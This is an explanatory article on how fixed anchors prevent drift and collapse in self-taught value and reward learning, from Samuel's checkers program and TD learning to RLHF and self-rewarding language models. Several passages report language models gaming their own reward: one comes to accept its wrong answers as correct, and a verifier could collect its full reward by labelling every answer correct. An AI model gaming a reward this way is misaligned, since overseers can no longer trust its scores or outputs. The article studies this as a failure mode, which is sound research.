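# Fixed anchors against drift in self-taught value and reward learning

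## How a learner that grades itself can lose its target

Some machine-learning systems train on targets that they partly produce themselves. For example, a checkers program adjusts its evaluation of one position towards its own evaluation of a later one, and a language model is rewarded according to its own grading of its answers. This means people don't have to mark every move or answer, but the system's estimates can come to agree with one another while no longer matching what they are meant to measure. Since the 1950s designers have tried to prevent this by including something in the training loop that the learner cannot change, such as one term of a score, the result of a game, a set of human judgments or a proof checker.

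### Policies, values and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical scores. A *policy* is the rule that picks the program's actions; in tic-tac-toe it might include "take the centre square if it is free". A *reward* is a number the program receives for what happens, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost or drawn one. Rewards often come late, so most methods also learn a *value function*, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given position. In tic-tac-toe, a value of 0.8 means an estimated 80 per cent chance of winning from that position. For many tasks no rule can compute the reward, so a separate *reward model*, fitted to people's preferences, provides a score instead. It might give 2.0 to a clear summary and 0.5 to a muddled one.

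*Bootstrapping* means training an estimate towards a target that the learner computes partly from its own estimates. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook of the field, illustrate it with a tic-tac-toe player that keeps a table of values and, after most moves, applies the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the earlier position, s′ is the later one, and α is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. With α at 0.1, the value of a position rises from 0.5 to 0.53 when the next position is valued at 0.8. The program has moved one guess towards another before the game is won or lost, on the assumption that the later guess is better informed.

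A program can avoid bootstrapping by waiting for each game to end and averaging the results. Sutton and Barto prefer bootstrapping because a program that uses it often learns much faster and does not have to store everything that happened between a prediction and the final result.

### A chain of two positions

A small example shows what can go wrong. Position A always leads to position B, and B always leads to the end. The training rule pulls each position's value towards the value of the next position.

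Suppose first that the learner is never told how the chain ends. It then has nothing to compare V(B) with, and the rule is satisfied whenever V(A) = V(B). If V(A) starts at 0.2, V(B) starts at 0.6 and α = 0.5, V(A) rises to 0.4, then 0.5, then 0.55, and converges to 0.6. If V(B) had started at 0.1, both values would have ended at 0.1. V(A) = V(B) = c satisfies the rule for every number c, and the c the learner ends with is its initial guess for V(B). The training error is zero in every case, so it can't be used to check whether c is right.

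Adding one true outcome, a reward of 1 at the end, gives B a target that does not depend on any estimate. From the same starting point, the pair (V(A), V(B)) goes to (0.4, 0.8), then (0.6, 0.9), then (0.75, 0.95), and both values approach 1. This is now the only solution, because V(B) must equal 1 and V(A) must equal V(B).

The outcome at the end of the chain is an *anchor*, a part of the training loop that the learner cannot change and that ties its targets to something outside the learner. If a programmer fixed V(B) at 0.6 by hand, the chain would again have a single solution, but that number would not be based on how the chain ends, so it would not be an anchor. An anchor does not guarantee a correct result, because the record that enters the loop can differ from the *ground truth*, the fact or judgment that the learned objective should track. If somebody misrecorded the outcome as 0,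 the values would settle on 0 just as reliably.

Sutton and Barto similarly argue that this kind of learning makes a value function consistent with itself, but that something else must tie it to the true values. They question that tie in Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which relied on a fixed piece-advantage term. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that when a language model's outputs become its inputs, at least one stage of the loop needs an anchor outside the model. Its argument is conceptual rather than experimental, though it draws on earlier findings that models correct themselves poorly when they rely only on their own judgment.

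### Preferences from people and from models

With language models the ground truth is often what people prefer, and no final position exists to supply it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most influential answer to that problem. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages:

1. A language model that has already learned from a large body of text trains further on good answers written by people.
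2. People compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, which is now the policy, so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

The second stage usually assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores r₁ and r₂:

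P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that about 73 per cent of choices will go to the higher-scoring answer. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so the comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the scores. That level resembles the free constant c in the chain, but it does no harm here because shifting it leaves the answers in the same order, whereas a value function that gives every position the same number cannot rank them.

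In the third stage, the policy could move far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Training therefore usually subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the policy and a *reference model*, a stored copy of the policy typically taken after the first stage. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. During this stage, the policy cannot alter the reference model or the reward model, which was trained on human labels.

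Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the same procedure but uses a model instead of people to compare answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces one version to Bai and colleagues in 2022, in which the labelling model works from a "constitution", a set of principles written by people. The model's preferences may be used to train a reward model, or a model may score the policy's answers directly during training, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training*, people's labels are noisy but have relatively little systematic bias, while a model's labels have less noise and more systematic bias. Noise tends to average out over many labels, but a consistent bias remains, and the model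 being trained will learn it efficiently.

The labelling model in RLAIF may be a separate and stronger system, or it may be the learner itself. In the second case, one model writes the answers, grades them and trains on the grades.

### Drift, collapse and divergence

*Drift* is the gradual movement of a learned objective or behaviour away from its ground truth. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured it in a small language model that answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and then trained on its verdicts. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the model accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. Zhou also ran a control with the same algorithm and data but rewarded matches with the true answer. In that run the model's verdicts did not inflate,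 and accuracy rose by three percentage points. The drift therefore came from the source of the reward, not the training method.

The size of the gap is partly due to the set-up. Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers for training to make more persuasive. When the model could reason step by step, the gap between acceptance and accuracy shrank to roughly 9 to 13 points. Zhou also calls the concealed answer key a "hidden anchor", a slightly different sense of "anchor" from the one defined above. In the main experiment, Zhou used the key only to measure drift. True answers constrained training, and so were an anchor in this report's sense, only in the control run.

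Drift can happen even when a model's answers are checked against an answer key. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) uses the term for reasoning errors that compound as a model repeatedly trains on its own solutions. Because the key checks only the final answer, a solution can pass despite faulty steps, and the model then learns those steps.

*Collapse* means reaching a degenerate state that satisfies the training signal but is useless for the task. A game program would collapse if it gave every position the same value. In *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), one language model writes questions about long documents, answers them, and verifies the answers. The verifier makes eight yes-or-no judgments of each answer and earns a reward for each judgment that agrees with the majority. It could therefore collect the full reward every time by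 labelling every answer correct. Yang, Fu and colleagues report that the system collapses in this way if the verifier learns only from its own majority votes, because errors accumulate until it labels every answer correct.

To prevent this, Yang, Shen and colleagues train the verifier mainly on cases where its majority vote agrees with the result of a simple rule that checks whether the response contains the reference answer. The rule is fixed, but the reference answer comes from the same model, which also writes the questions, so only part of this check lies outside the learner.

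Drift can end in collapse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this can happen when a model treats its own most frequent answer as correct, a substitute label known as a *pseudo-label*. If that answer is wrong, training rewards it and makes it more frequent, so it is more likely to be chosen as the label again. Correct answers receive no reward and disappear. The model then has little left to correct itself with, since almost every sample repeats the same mistake.

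Numerical divergence is a separate problem in which the estimates grow without limit, sometimes even when every true value is zero. Divergence is hard to overlook, but drift and collapse can both leave the training score looking excellent.

### Stable and wrong

Convergence does not show that a self-grading learner is improving. Over five rounds of stable training in Zhou's experiment, the judge's acceptance rate rose to about 90 per cent and held there, but accuracy stayed flat.

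Sutton and Barto give a cleaner example, called A-split, in which the learner even sees the true outcomes. Every episode starts in A and moves with equal probability to B, where it ends with a reward of 1, or to C, where it ends with 0. The true values are ½ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and the ordinary bootstrapping rule finds them. Another method minimises the average squared difference between successive estimates, counting the final reward as the last in the sequence. It converges reliably to the correct value of ½ for A, but to incorrect values of ¾ for B and ¼ for C.

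The arithmetic shows why:

| Values of A, B, C | Squared jump, first step | Squared jump, second step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½, 1, 0 (true) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| ½, ¾, ¼ (learned) | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The wrong values score twice as well as the right ones on the method's own measure. The ordinary rule moves only the earlier estimate towards the later one. This method also moves the later estimate, which is the target, towards the earlier one. The outcomes stayed fixed throughout, but the learner still reached a wrong answer because of how the training rule used them.

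Something similar seems to hold for language models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that optimisation dynamics alone can make a self-trained model worse, even when the reward model is not at fault, and that self-training loops do not stabilise themselves even on tasks with checkable answers. An anchor removes some wrong solutions, but whether it removes the ones that training would otherwise find depends on the rest of the loop.

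### What a loop can hold fixed

Designers have held six main kinds of thing fixed, often more than one at once.

| Held fixed | Example | Still free to change |
|---|---|---|
| A term in the score | The piece-advantage term in Samuel's checkers program | The weights of the other terms |
| An outcome | Who won a finished game | The values of all earlier positions |
| An old copy | A reference model with a penalty for departing from it | Any behaviour that earns more than the penalty costs |
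| A stock of human labels | People's choices between pairs of answers | Scores for answers unlike the labelled ones |
| A text | Written principles for a model that labels answers | How the model applies the principles |
| An outside checker | A program that runs code against a set of tests | Whatever the tests leave out |

These anchors tie the learner to different things. The result of a game is the ground truth if winning is all that matters. An old copy of the policy keeps the learner near its past behaviour, which helps only to the extent that the behaviour was good. A set of tests is independent of the policy but may still miss the one case the programmer cared about. Yang, Fu and colleagues therefore evaluate a reward's validity separately from its independence from the policy.

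## Samuel's checkers program and its fixed piece-advantage term

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that learned checkers by adjusting its own evaluation of positions. After eight to ten hours of play on an IBM computer, it played better than Samuel did. He gave it the rules, a "sense of direction" and a list of features that might matter. For almost every feature, the program had to learn how much it mattered and whether it was good or bad. The exception was piece advantage. Having more pieces than the opponent always counted in the program's favour, and learning could not change that.

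### How the program scored a position

The program's score for a position was a sum, which Samuel called the scoring polynomial:

score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Each x compares the two sides on one feature, such as how many men a side has on eight central squares or how many squares it can move to. The program subtracts one side's score from the other's, so changing sides reverses the sign. Each w is a positive or negative weight that the program sets for itself. The program uses 16 features at a time from a list of 38, of which 27 are simple and 11 combine simple ones.

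Piece advantage was not on this list. The program computed it separately, valuing kings and ordinary men in a three-to-two ratio, and adjusted it to make even trades attractive when the program was ahead and unattractive when it was behind. A player loses at checkers by being unable to move, usually because they have no pieces left. The program tested for that separately and left it out of the score, so piece advantage was the most direct sign of success in the score.

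To choose a move, the program looked ahead at least three moves, counting each side's moves separately, and as far as 20 where captures were pending. It scored the position at the end of each sequence of moves and worked backwards. Suppose it has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent's replies lead to positions that score +7 and −3, and after the second they lead to +2 and +4. The opponent will presumably choose the reply that is worst for the program, so the first move is worth −3 and the second +2. The program plays the second, and +2 becomes the *backed-up score* of the current position.

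### Learning from delta

Samuel saw a logical difficulty in teaching the program to score better, because the only measure of performance available during a game was the same polynomial that he wanted to improve. His solution relied on the look-ahead. A crude score is less misleading several moves later, when a threatened capture has either happened or not. The program therefore saved the score of each position it met and, on its next turn, compared it with the backed-up score of the new position:

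delta = backed-up score now − score saved at the previous turn

If the saved score is −1 and the backed-up score is +2, delta is +3. The saved score was apparently too pessimistic, so terms that contributed positively to it should get more weight and terms that contributed negatively should get less. A negative delta calls for the opposite correction. This is bootstrapping, since the program itself computes both scores.

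The program based each term's weight on a running correlation between the sign of the term's contribution and the sign of delta, rather than changing the weight in proportion to delta. The weights were powers of 2, with the largest permitted weight going to the term with the highest correlation and smaller ones to the others. If a correlation turned negative, the program reversed the sign of the term. Small differences in correlation could become large differences in weight. After 42 games in one series of tests, the leading term had a correlation of 0.45 and a weight of 2¹⁸ (with a negative sign), while the twelfth had a correlation of 0.10 and a weight of 2⁴, about 16,000 times smaller.

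The program also used delta to choose which terms stayed in use. After every move, it gave a mark to the term with the lowest correlation. A term with eight marks moved to the back of a queue of 22 reserve terms, and the term at the front replaced it. On average, the program replaced a term every eight moves and returned a rejected term to use after 176 moves.

The piece-advantage term was exempt from these adjustments, but it had extra influence on the other terms. The program doubled its corrections to the correlations when a change in the balance of pieces contributed to delta, and quadrupled them when delta was large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss.

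### Two reasons to keep the term fixed

Samuel's first reason for keeping the term fixed was that its sign defines the task. In give-away checkers, the winner is the player who gets rid of all their pieces or cannot move. Samuel observed that reversing the sign would make the program play this game instead, and that learning could then only make it better at giving pieces away. Delta could not reveal the mistake, because a program can learn to predict piece losses as consistently as piece gains. Samuel concluded that the experimenter must fix the sign, and he called the term in effect "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task".

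Piece advantage is still only a proxy for winning, and it suits ordinary checkers better than give-away checkers. Having few pieces is an unreliable sign of success in the give-away game because, as Osman and Mańdziuk point out in *TD-GAC*, an opponent can easily force a player with a single king to capture everything else on the board. Their program used features based on Samuel's but did not fix the weight of piece advantage. It gave fixed values to won, lost and drawn final positions.

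Samuel gives the second reason in footnote 18. He had argued that play would improve as the score of the current position came closer to the score of the position at the end of the most likely line of play. In the footnote, he admits that this argument is fallacious, because the program might keep only terms that never change and have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board.

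Suppose the program's only term counts the 32 squares used in checkers and has a weight of 2. Every position then scores 64. The program saves 64, looks ahead, finds 64 at the end of every line and backs up a score of 64. Delta is 64 − 64 = 0 on this turn and on every later one, so the program never corrects anything. The 64 is the arbitrary constant from the chain of two positions, spread over a whole game. (Under Samuel's rule of subtracting one side's points from the other's, a count of squares would come to 0 everywhere, with the same result.)

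Now suppose the score also includes piece advantage with a fixed weight of 100, simplified so that each man counts as one. The score is still 64 while the sides are level. Then the opponent attacks two of the program's men at once, and the program's look-ahead shows that it will lose one of them whatever it does. The backed-up score falls to 64 − 100 = −36, and delta is −36 − 64 = −100.

One of Samuel's features detects pieces placed so that an opponent could attack two of them at once. If its contribution was negative just before the loss, its correlation with delta rises and it gains weight. The count of squares contributed +64 before this loss and will also contribute +64 before every gain. If gains and losses are about equally common, its correlation with delta stays near zero and the replacement rule eventually removes it.

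### Whether other weights could cancel it

Samuel wrote that forcing the program to include the piece-advantage term "prevents" the collapse into invariant terms. Sutton and Barto think this is too strong. In their view, a large fixed weight may make useless evaluation functions less likely, but "it does not prohibit them", because the modifiable weights could take values that cancel the fixed one. They also object that Samuel's method lacked rewards and special treatment of the final positions of games, either of which could have tied the scores to the true values.

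A score with two terms is enough to show the cancellation. Let P be the program's advantage in pieces, with a fixed weight of 100, and let Q be the number of squares its pieces occupy minus the number the opponent's pieces occupy. Q has an adjustable weight w:

score = 100P + wQ

When there are no kings on the board and each man counts as one, P and Q are always equal.

| w | Score when level | Score when one man ahead | Score when one man behind | Delta on losing a man from level |
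|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| −80 | 0 | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the fixed term keeps its original weight, yet losing a man no longer changes the score. The anchor fixes only one part of the sum, so the learner can still cancel its effect on the total. A similar problem can arise in current systems that add a fixed reward to a learned one.

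Exact cancellation would have been difficult in Samuel's program because none of the features he lists is a plain count of pieces, and the piece-advantage term also depended on kings and on which side was ahead. Partial cancellation is easier to imagine. For instance, the number of squares a side can move to tends to rise with its number of pieces, so a negative weight on that feature would offset some of the piece advantage. The cancellation would not have to be perfect for learning to stop, because the program ignored deltas below a minimum size.

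Whether the learning rule would move towards such weights depends on the play. If the program usually wins more pieces once it is a man ahead, positive values of Q come before positive deltas, so Q gets a positive weight and moves away from cancellation. Q gets a negative weight if the program usually loses that advantage, which could happen when it scores a position after its own capture but before the opponent's recapture. Samuel found errors caused by pending captures in the first version of the learning procedure, and he corrected them by adding a short search before the program scored a position.

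Sutton and Barto are therefore right that fixing the term does not rule out a constant score, but their argument does not show that the program ever reached one.

### Alpha, Beta and the other stabilisers

Samuel first tried to have the program generalise from its experience while it played both sides of the board, but these attempts were relatively unsuccessful. He then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout the game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta took over Alpha's polynomial for the next game. If Beta won or was ahead, Alpha received a black mark.

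Alpha played against Beta, which did not change during a game, but Alpha's targets still came from its own polynomial, which it used to predict both sides' moves when it looked ahead. The result of the game affected learning only through the decision about which player's weights to keep. Sutton and Barto wanted wins and losses to enter delta as fixed values, but Samuel's program did not do this.

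Samuel treated three black marks as a sign that Alpha was learning badly, so the program then set the weight of Alpha's leading adjustable term to zero. He compared learning to a search for the highest point in a landscape with many lesser peaks, where the program could get stuck. Removing the leading term was a crude way to move it off a lesser peak.

Sutton and Barto give another explanation, that resetting the weight may have moved the program away from evaluations that were consistent but had little to do with winning. They take the need for the reset as a sign that the program could get worse with experience, and they describe Samuel as intervening to do it. According to the 1959 paper, the program normally reset the weight itself, although an operator could also restore earlier settings by hand. Samuel's results fit either explanation, because a program on a lesser peak and one with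 a nearly meaningless score would both lose games to Beta.

The other precautions dealt with instability inside the learning rule, and one of them concerned out-of-date scores. Suppose a position scores 10, and the program then corrects its weights so that the same position would score 14. If the next backed-up score is also 14, comparing it with the old score gives a delta of +4, although nothing on the board has improved, and the program corrects the same error twice. Samuel neglected this at first, and the weights oscillated. He compared this to an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback. He fixed the problem by making the program recompute the saved score after each correction.

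New terms caused a different disturbance, because after a single move a new term's correlation with delta was either +1 or −1, which could send it straight to the top of the list. Samuel made the program treat each new term as if it had already been used 16 times with a correlation of zero, so one agreement with delta raised its correlation to only 1/16. He also had the calculation count at most 256 past uses, so that recent games could outweigh old ones.

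The minimum size for delta, normally set at the average of the current weights, kept small fluctuations from changing the polynomial at all.

These last measures made the weights steadier, but they could not have helped against a constant score, because it produces no oscillations to damp. Losses to Beta might have revealed a constant score, if Beta's own weights were still good enough to win.

### Two series of 28 games

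Samuel tested the procedure in a first series of 28 games between Alpha and Beta. He began with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all with equal weights. An average game had 68 moves, of which about 20 led to changes in the polynomial.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes at the top of the list of terms | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | at least 14 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | at least 8 | improving, but still rather bad |
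| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8 | "tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | at least 4 | approaching "a better-than-average player" |

Alpha won 16 games and lost 12. This record is weak evidence of how well it played, because Beta inherited Alpha's improvements. Alpha lost five of the last seven games, when it was playing its best. The opinions of human players are better evidence of progress, though they are informal.

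The learning was also erratic. At least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point. Two of them later regained the largest weight with the opposite sign, so the program had at different times counted the same feature most heavily in favor of a position and most heavily against it.

Samuel traced part of the trouble to blunders by the opponent, Beta. A blunder produced a positive delta even when Alpha's earlier score had been reasonable, so he made the program correct fewer terms when delta was positive. He also slowed the introduction of new terms from one every eight moves to one every 32.

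The program also credited positions that allowed spectacular moves and overlooked the quieter moves that had prepared them. Samuel extended the comparison further back, until delta exceeded its minimum, so that earlier positions received some of the credit. Finally, he had Beta adopt Alpha's polynomial only after Alpha had won a majority of games, since a single win might be luck.

With these changes, Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games in a second series, lost four and drew six. Samuel took the fall in losses and the number of draws as signs of greater stability, but he warned that the figures for the two series are not strictly comparable. Beta adopted Alpha's polynomial less often in the second series, partly by design and partly because a programming error disabled the procedure during some of the tests. These less frequent updates may have made Beta easier to beat and so improved Alpha's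 record. Samuel also used the first series to choose the initial terms, though he ignored the weights from that series.

The behaviour of the weights is more convincing than the win count. After 13 or 14 games, the program corrected many weights that had started with the wrong sign. The weights began to settle after 31 or 32 games, and another 20 games, played after the first 42, confirmed the general trend. Samuel still cautioned that there had been too few games to show that the procedure was completely stable or would find the best weights. Neither series tested a version that could change the piece-advantage term, so the results cannot show how much keeping it fixed contributed to the stability.

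With a piece advantage, the program usually won quickly, but after 28 games it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. This failure shows a limit of the fixed term, because the piece count in that ending does not change until the final capture. Unless the look-ahead reaches that capture, the term gives the same value to a move that makes progress and a move that wastes time.

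Samuel had faced this problem in a separate method, rote learning, in which the program stored positions with their backed-up scores. A program that has stored many winning positions may wander among them without ever winning. To address this, he shrank a score slightly each time the program carried it back one move, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one. He reported that several early attempts at learning had failed because the program lacked such a sense of direction.

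### From self-play to the games of masters

Samuel reported a different source of targets in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967). He had transcribed about 250,000 positions from published games, most of them draws between masters. Where one side had won, he used only the winner's moves. For each position, the program evaluated the possible moves and compared them with the recorded move.

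For each feature, the program counted how many alternative moves gave a lower value than the book move (L) and how many gave a higher value (H). The weight of the feature was then

C = (L − H) / (L + H)

If 30 alternatives had lower values and 10 had higher ones, C would be 20/40, or 0.5. A feature whose value was always higher for the book move than for the alternatives would get a weight of 1, and one whose value was always lower would get −1. The number of squares on the board is the same after every move, so it would add nothing to either count and could never receive a weight. The invariant terms of footnote 18 are harmless here because the target is now a person's choice of move rather than the program's own later score.

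Learning was also much faster. The program could process 300 to 600 book moves a minute, compared with about one move a minute in games, and it no longer needed the earlier techniques for assigning credit, which Samuel now called "unreliable". The method assumes that the book move is the only correct one. Samuel acknowledged that a position may have several good moves and that books contain errors, but he expected the process to work if the books were usually right.

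He also replaced the weighted sum with *signature tables*, which store a separate value for each combination of a few features. This let the program learn that a feature was good in one setting and bad in another. In the best run, after roughly 180,000 book moves, the tables scored 0.48 on a similar measure of agreement with the books, compared with 0.26 for the weighted sum. These scores mean that the tables ranked the book move above about 74 per cent of the alternatives and the weighted sum ranked it above about 63 per cent, both with almost no look-ahead.

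The program still could not beat the best players. In a 1965 match, world champion W. F. Hellman won all four games played by mail against a version that used the weighted sum, and drew one hurried game over the board.

Samuel expected the signature tables to do much better with longer training. In an unpublished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he wrote that these hopes "were never realized". Even players well below master level found basic limitations in the program and steered it into lines of play that it handled very badly. He did not immediately see how to fix this, and with other work pressing, he gave up the project.

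The epilogue does not identify the limitations, but the choice of training games may have contributed to them. Masters rarely enter the odd positions that an ordinary player might try, so their recorded moves, though an anchor, gave the program little information about those positions. Samuel had noted in 1967 that some table entries were still empty after 100,000 book positions, and that the program had to fill them by estimating from neighbouring entries.

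Samuel thought the problem was that the program had been shown the experts' moves but not the reasons for them. Masters had struggled to justify their chosen moves, which were often only less bad than the others, so he now proposed asking them what was wrong with the moves they rejected.

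## Real outcomes, reference values and frozen copies in temporal-difference learning

Samuel's program learned without comparing its last score with the result of the game. Sutton (1988) added this comparison in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* by ending every sequence of predictions with an outcome from outside the program, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The program then has to predict that outcome, so nobody needs to fix a term by hand to keep the score from becoming constant.

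### Replacing the last prediction with the result

Suppose a program makes the predictions P₁, P₂, …, Pₘ during a game that ends with the outcome z. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, adjusts each weight w after each prediction:

w ← w + α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × (rate at which Pₜ rises with w)

If the program stores a separate value for every position, the last factor is 1 and the formula reduces to the tic-tac-toe rule. At the end of the game there is no next prediction, so z replaces Pₘ₊₁.

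This simplest version is called TD(0). In the more general TD(λ), each change in prediction also corrects earlier predictions, and the correction is multiplied by λ for each step back. At λ = 1, a program whose predictions are weighted sums makes the same total changes to its weights as if it had trained every prediction directly on the outcome.

Sutton illustrates the method with a random walk along seven states, A to G. The walk starts at D, moves left or right with equal probability, and ends with outcome 0 at A or 1 at G. The correct predictions for B to F are therefore 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

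Suppose every prediction starts at 0.5 and the first walk goes D, E, F, G. Moving from D to E and from E to F changes nothing, because the predictions are equal. F's target is the outcome, 1, so with α = 0.1 its prediction rises to 0.55. If the same walk is repeated, E's prediction rises to 0.505 on the second walk and D's rises to 0.5005 on the third. Information about the outcome enters at the end and moves back one state at a time. The predictions can't all stay equal, because walks ending at G pull F towards 1 and walks ending at A pull B towards 0.

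Sutton proved that, for processes of this kind, the average predictions of TD(0) converge to the correct ones from any starting weights. The proof requires a small enough step size and features that let the program set each state's prediction independently. It also relies on every sequence coming to an end. If p is the list of correct predictions, then

p = h + Qp

where Q holds the probabilities of moving between unfinished states and h is the part of each prediction that comes from ending on the next step. Because every sequence ends, this equation has only one solution. Without endings, h would be zero and each row of Q would add up to 1, so any constant list would satisfy p = Qp. That is the freedom Samuel tried to block with his piece-advantage term.

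Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and presented each set repeatedly until the weights settled. TD(0) had the lowest average error against the correct probabilities, while training every prediction directly on the outcome had the highest. Direct training fits the observed results as closely as possible, including chance variation. TD(0) instead finds the predictions that would be correct if the observed frequencies of each move were the true ones.

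Suppose a game-playing program has lost 90 per cent of the time from a familiar position. It then reaches that position from a new one, but happens to win. Training on the result would rate the new position as a win, whereas TD learning would rate it as bad because it led to the familiar one. Sutton notes that TD learning can also mislead, because the familiar position might always lead to a win when the program reaches it from the new one.

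Sutton also reports evidence that real outcomes are not always necessary. Christensen and Korf simplified Samuel's procedure without tying the final positions to results, and their preliminary findings were promising. Sutton concluded that outcomes may be critical to good theory but not strictly necessary for good performance.

### Backgammon from wins and losses

Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, tested the method on a much harder problem by training a neural network to play backgammon against itself, starting from random weights. This work led to the program TD-Gammon.

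The network received 198 numbers describing the board and whose turn it was. It estimated each side's chance of winning and of winning a gammon, which counts double. After each dice roll, it evaluated the positions the player could reach and chose the best one for that player. The network learned from the differences between successive estimates and from the result of the game. Tesauro pointed out that Samuel had needed to give his program a fixed intermediate goal, material advantage, and that the backgammon network had no such goal.

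Before training, the network won about 1 per cent of its games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems. The best self-taught network won 66.2 per cent, and the best network of the same design trained on a human expert's choices in more than 15,000 positions won 59.4 per cent. Each figure comes from 10,000 games. The self-taught network also won 55 per cent of its games against the expert-trained one and matched Neurogammon, a tournament-winning program that used hand-designed features. The largest network, with 40 hidden units, trained for 200,000 games over two weeks.

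Tesauro had worried that the network might settle into a self-consistent but poor strategy, since its own moves determined which positions it learned from. It still reached a strong level. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000), in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, describe later versions as competitive with the best human players, but note that several attempts to repeat the success in chess, Go and othello had failed by then. One advantage of backgammon is that the dice force the program into varied positions, even if it always chooses the move it rates highest.

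Real outcomes tie a program's predictions to winning, but good predictions don't guarantee good moves. Tesauro gives an example in which the true chances of winning after two moves are 84.6 and 84.0 per cent. A network that estimates them at 84.2 and 84.3 per cent is very accurate but chooses the wrong move, because it ranks the second move higher. Another network estimates them at 71.9 and 62.1 per cent, which is much less accurate, but it chooses the right move.

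He saw a similar effect in a simplified endgame for which he could calculate the exact probabilities. The prediction error kept falling during training, apart from random fluctuations, but the quality of the moves usually peaked after several tens of thousands of games and then declined. In the full game, the network's estimates were typically off by about 10 per cent, while good and bad moves usually differed by 1 per cent or less. It still played well, probably because much of the error was the same for every available move and cancelled out in the comparison.

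### Learning what the pieces are worth

When the targets include real outcomes, a program can learn the weight that Samuel fixed. Beal and Smith tested this in chess in 1997 with a program whose evaluation counted only the pieces on each side. The program played against itself, with some random moves, and used a form of TD learning adapted to look-ahead search. According to Baxter and colleagues, Beal and Smith wanted to know whether it would find piece values at least as good as the traditional ones: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. It did so in about 2,000 games.

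This is good evidence that the programmer does not have to supply the value of material. But it is a narrower test than Samuel's, because the evaluation contained no other features that could account for a piece's value or cancel it.

Baxter and colleagues used the same kind of learning in KnightCap, a chess program with many other features. They started it with standard piece values, set every other weight to zero and let it play people and programs on the internet. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150 in 308 games over three days. They avoided self-play because they expected it to make learning settle too early.

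Baxter and colleagues fixed KnightCap's pawn value only so that people could read the other weights in units of a pawn. When they let it change as well, it fell by less than 7 per cent over 1,764 games. KnightCap's scores got their meaning from the results of games, unlike those of Samuel's program, and fixing the pawn value made little difference.

### Tasks that never end

Many tasks, such as running a power grid or controlling a warehouse's stock, have no final position, so the total reward may be infinite. One solution is to *discount* future rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step counts as 9 now. The value of a state then equals its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next state. Adding a constant to every value no longer keeps the two sides of this equation equal, because adding 10 would raise the left side by 10 and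 the right side by only 9.

Another solution is to maximise the average reward per step. The value of a state then measures how much more reward will follow from it than the long-run average would provide, as *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) defines it for actions. Here the free constant returns. Suppose a machine alternates between state X, which pays 2, and state Y, which pays 0. The average reward is 1, so the values must satisfy

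v(X) = 2 − 1 + v(Y)

v(Y) = 0 − 1 + v(X)

Both equations require v(X) to exceed v(Y) by 1, but neither sets the overall level. The values could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100. *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) notes that solutions to the average-reward equation are never unique. As with a reward model's scores, the level doesn't matter when the learner only compares states.

The average reward isn't known in advance during learning, so if the learner simply adds rewards to later values, its estimates rise forever. *Relative value iteration* prevents this by measuring values against a reference. The simplest form subtracts the reference state's value from every value after each round, which keeps that state's value at 0. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces the method to White in 1963 and a more general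 version to Schweitzer in 1971.

A related form subtracts the reference value inside the update. With Y as the reference state and a step size of one half, the rule for the machine is

v(s) ← v(s) + ½ [r + v(s′) − v(Y) − v(s)]

Starting from (0, 0), the values of X and Y become (1, 0), then (1.5, 0.5), then (1.75, 0.75), and approach (2, 1). Starting from (100, 100), they become (51, 50), then (26.5, 25.5), and also approach (2, 1). In the limit, the two values differ by 1, as they should, and the value of the reference state equals the average reward.

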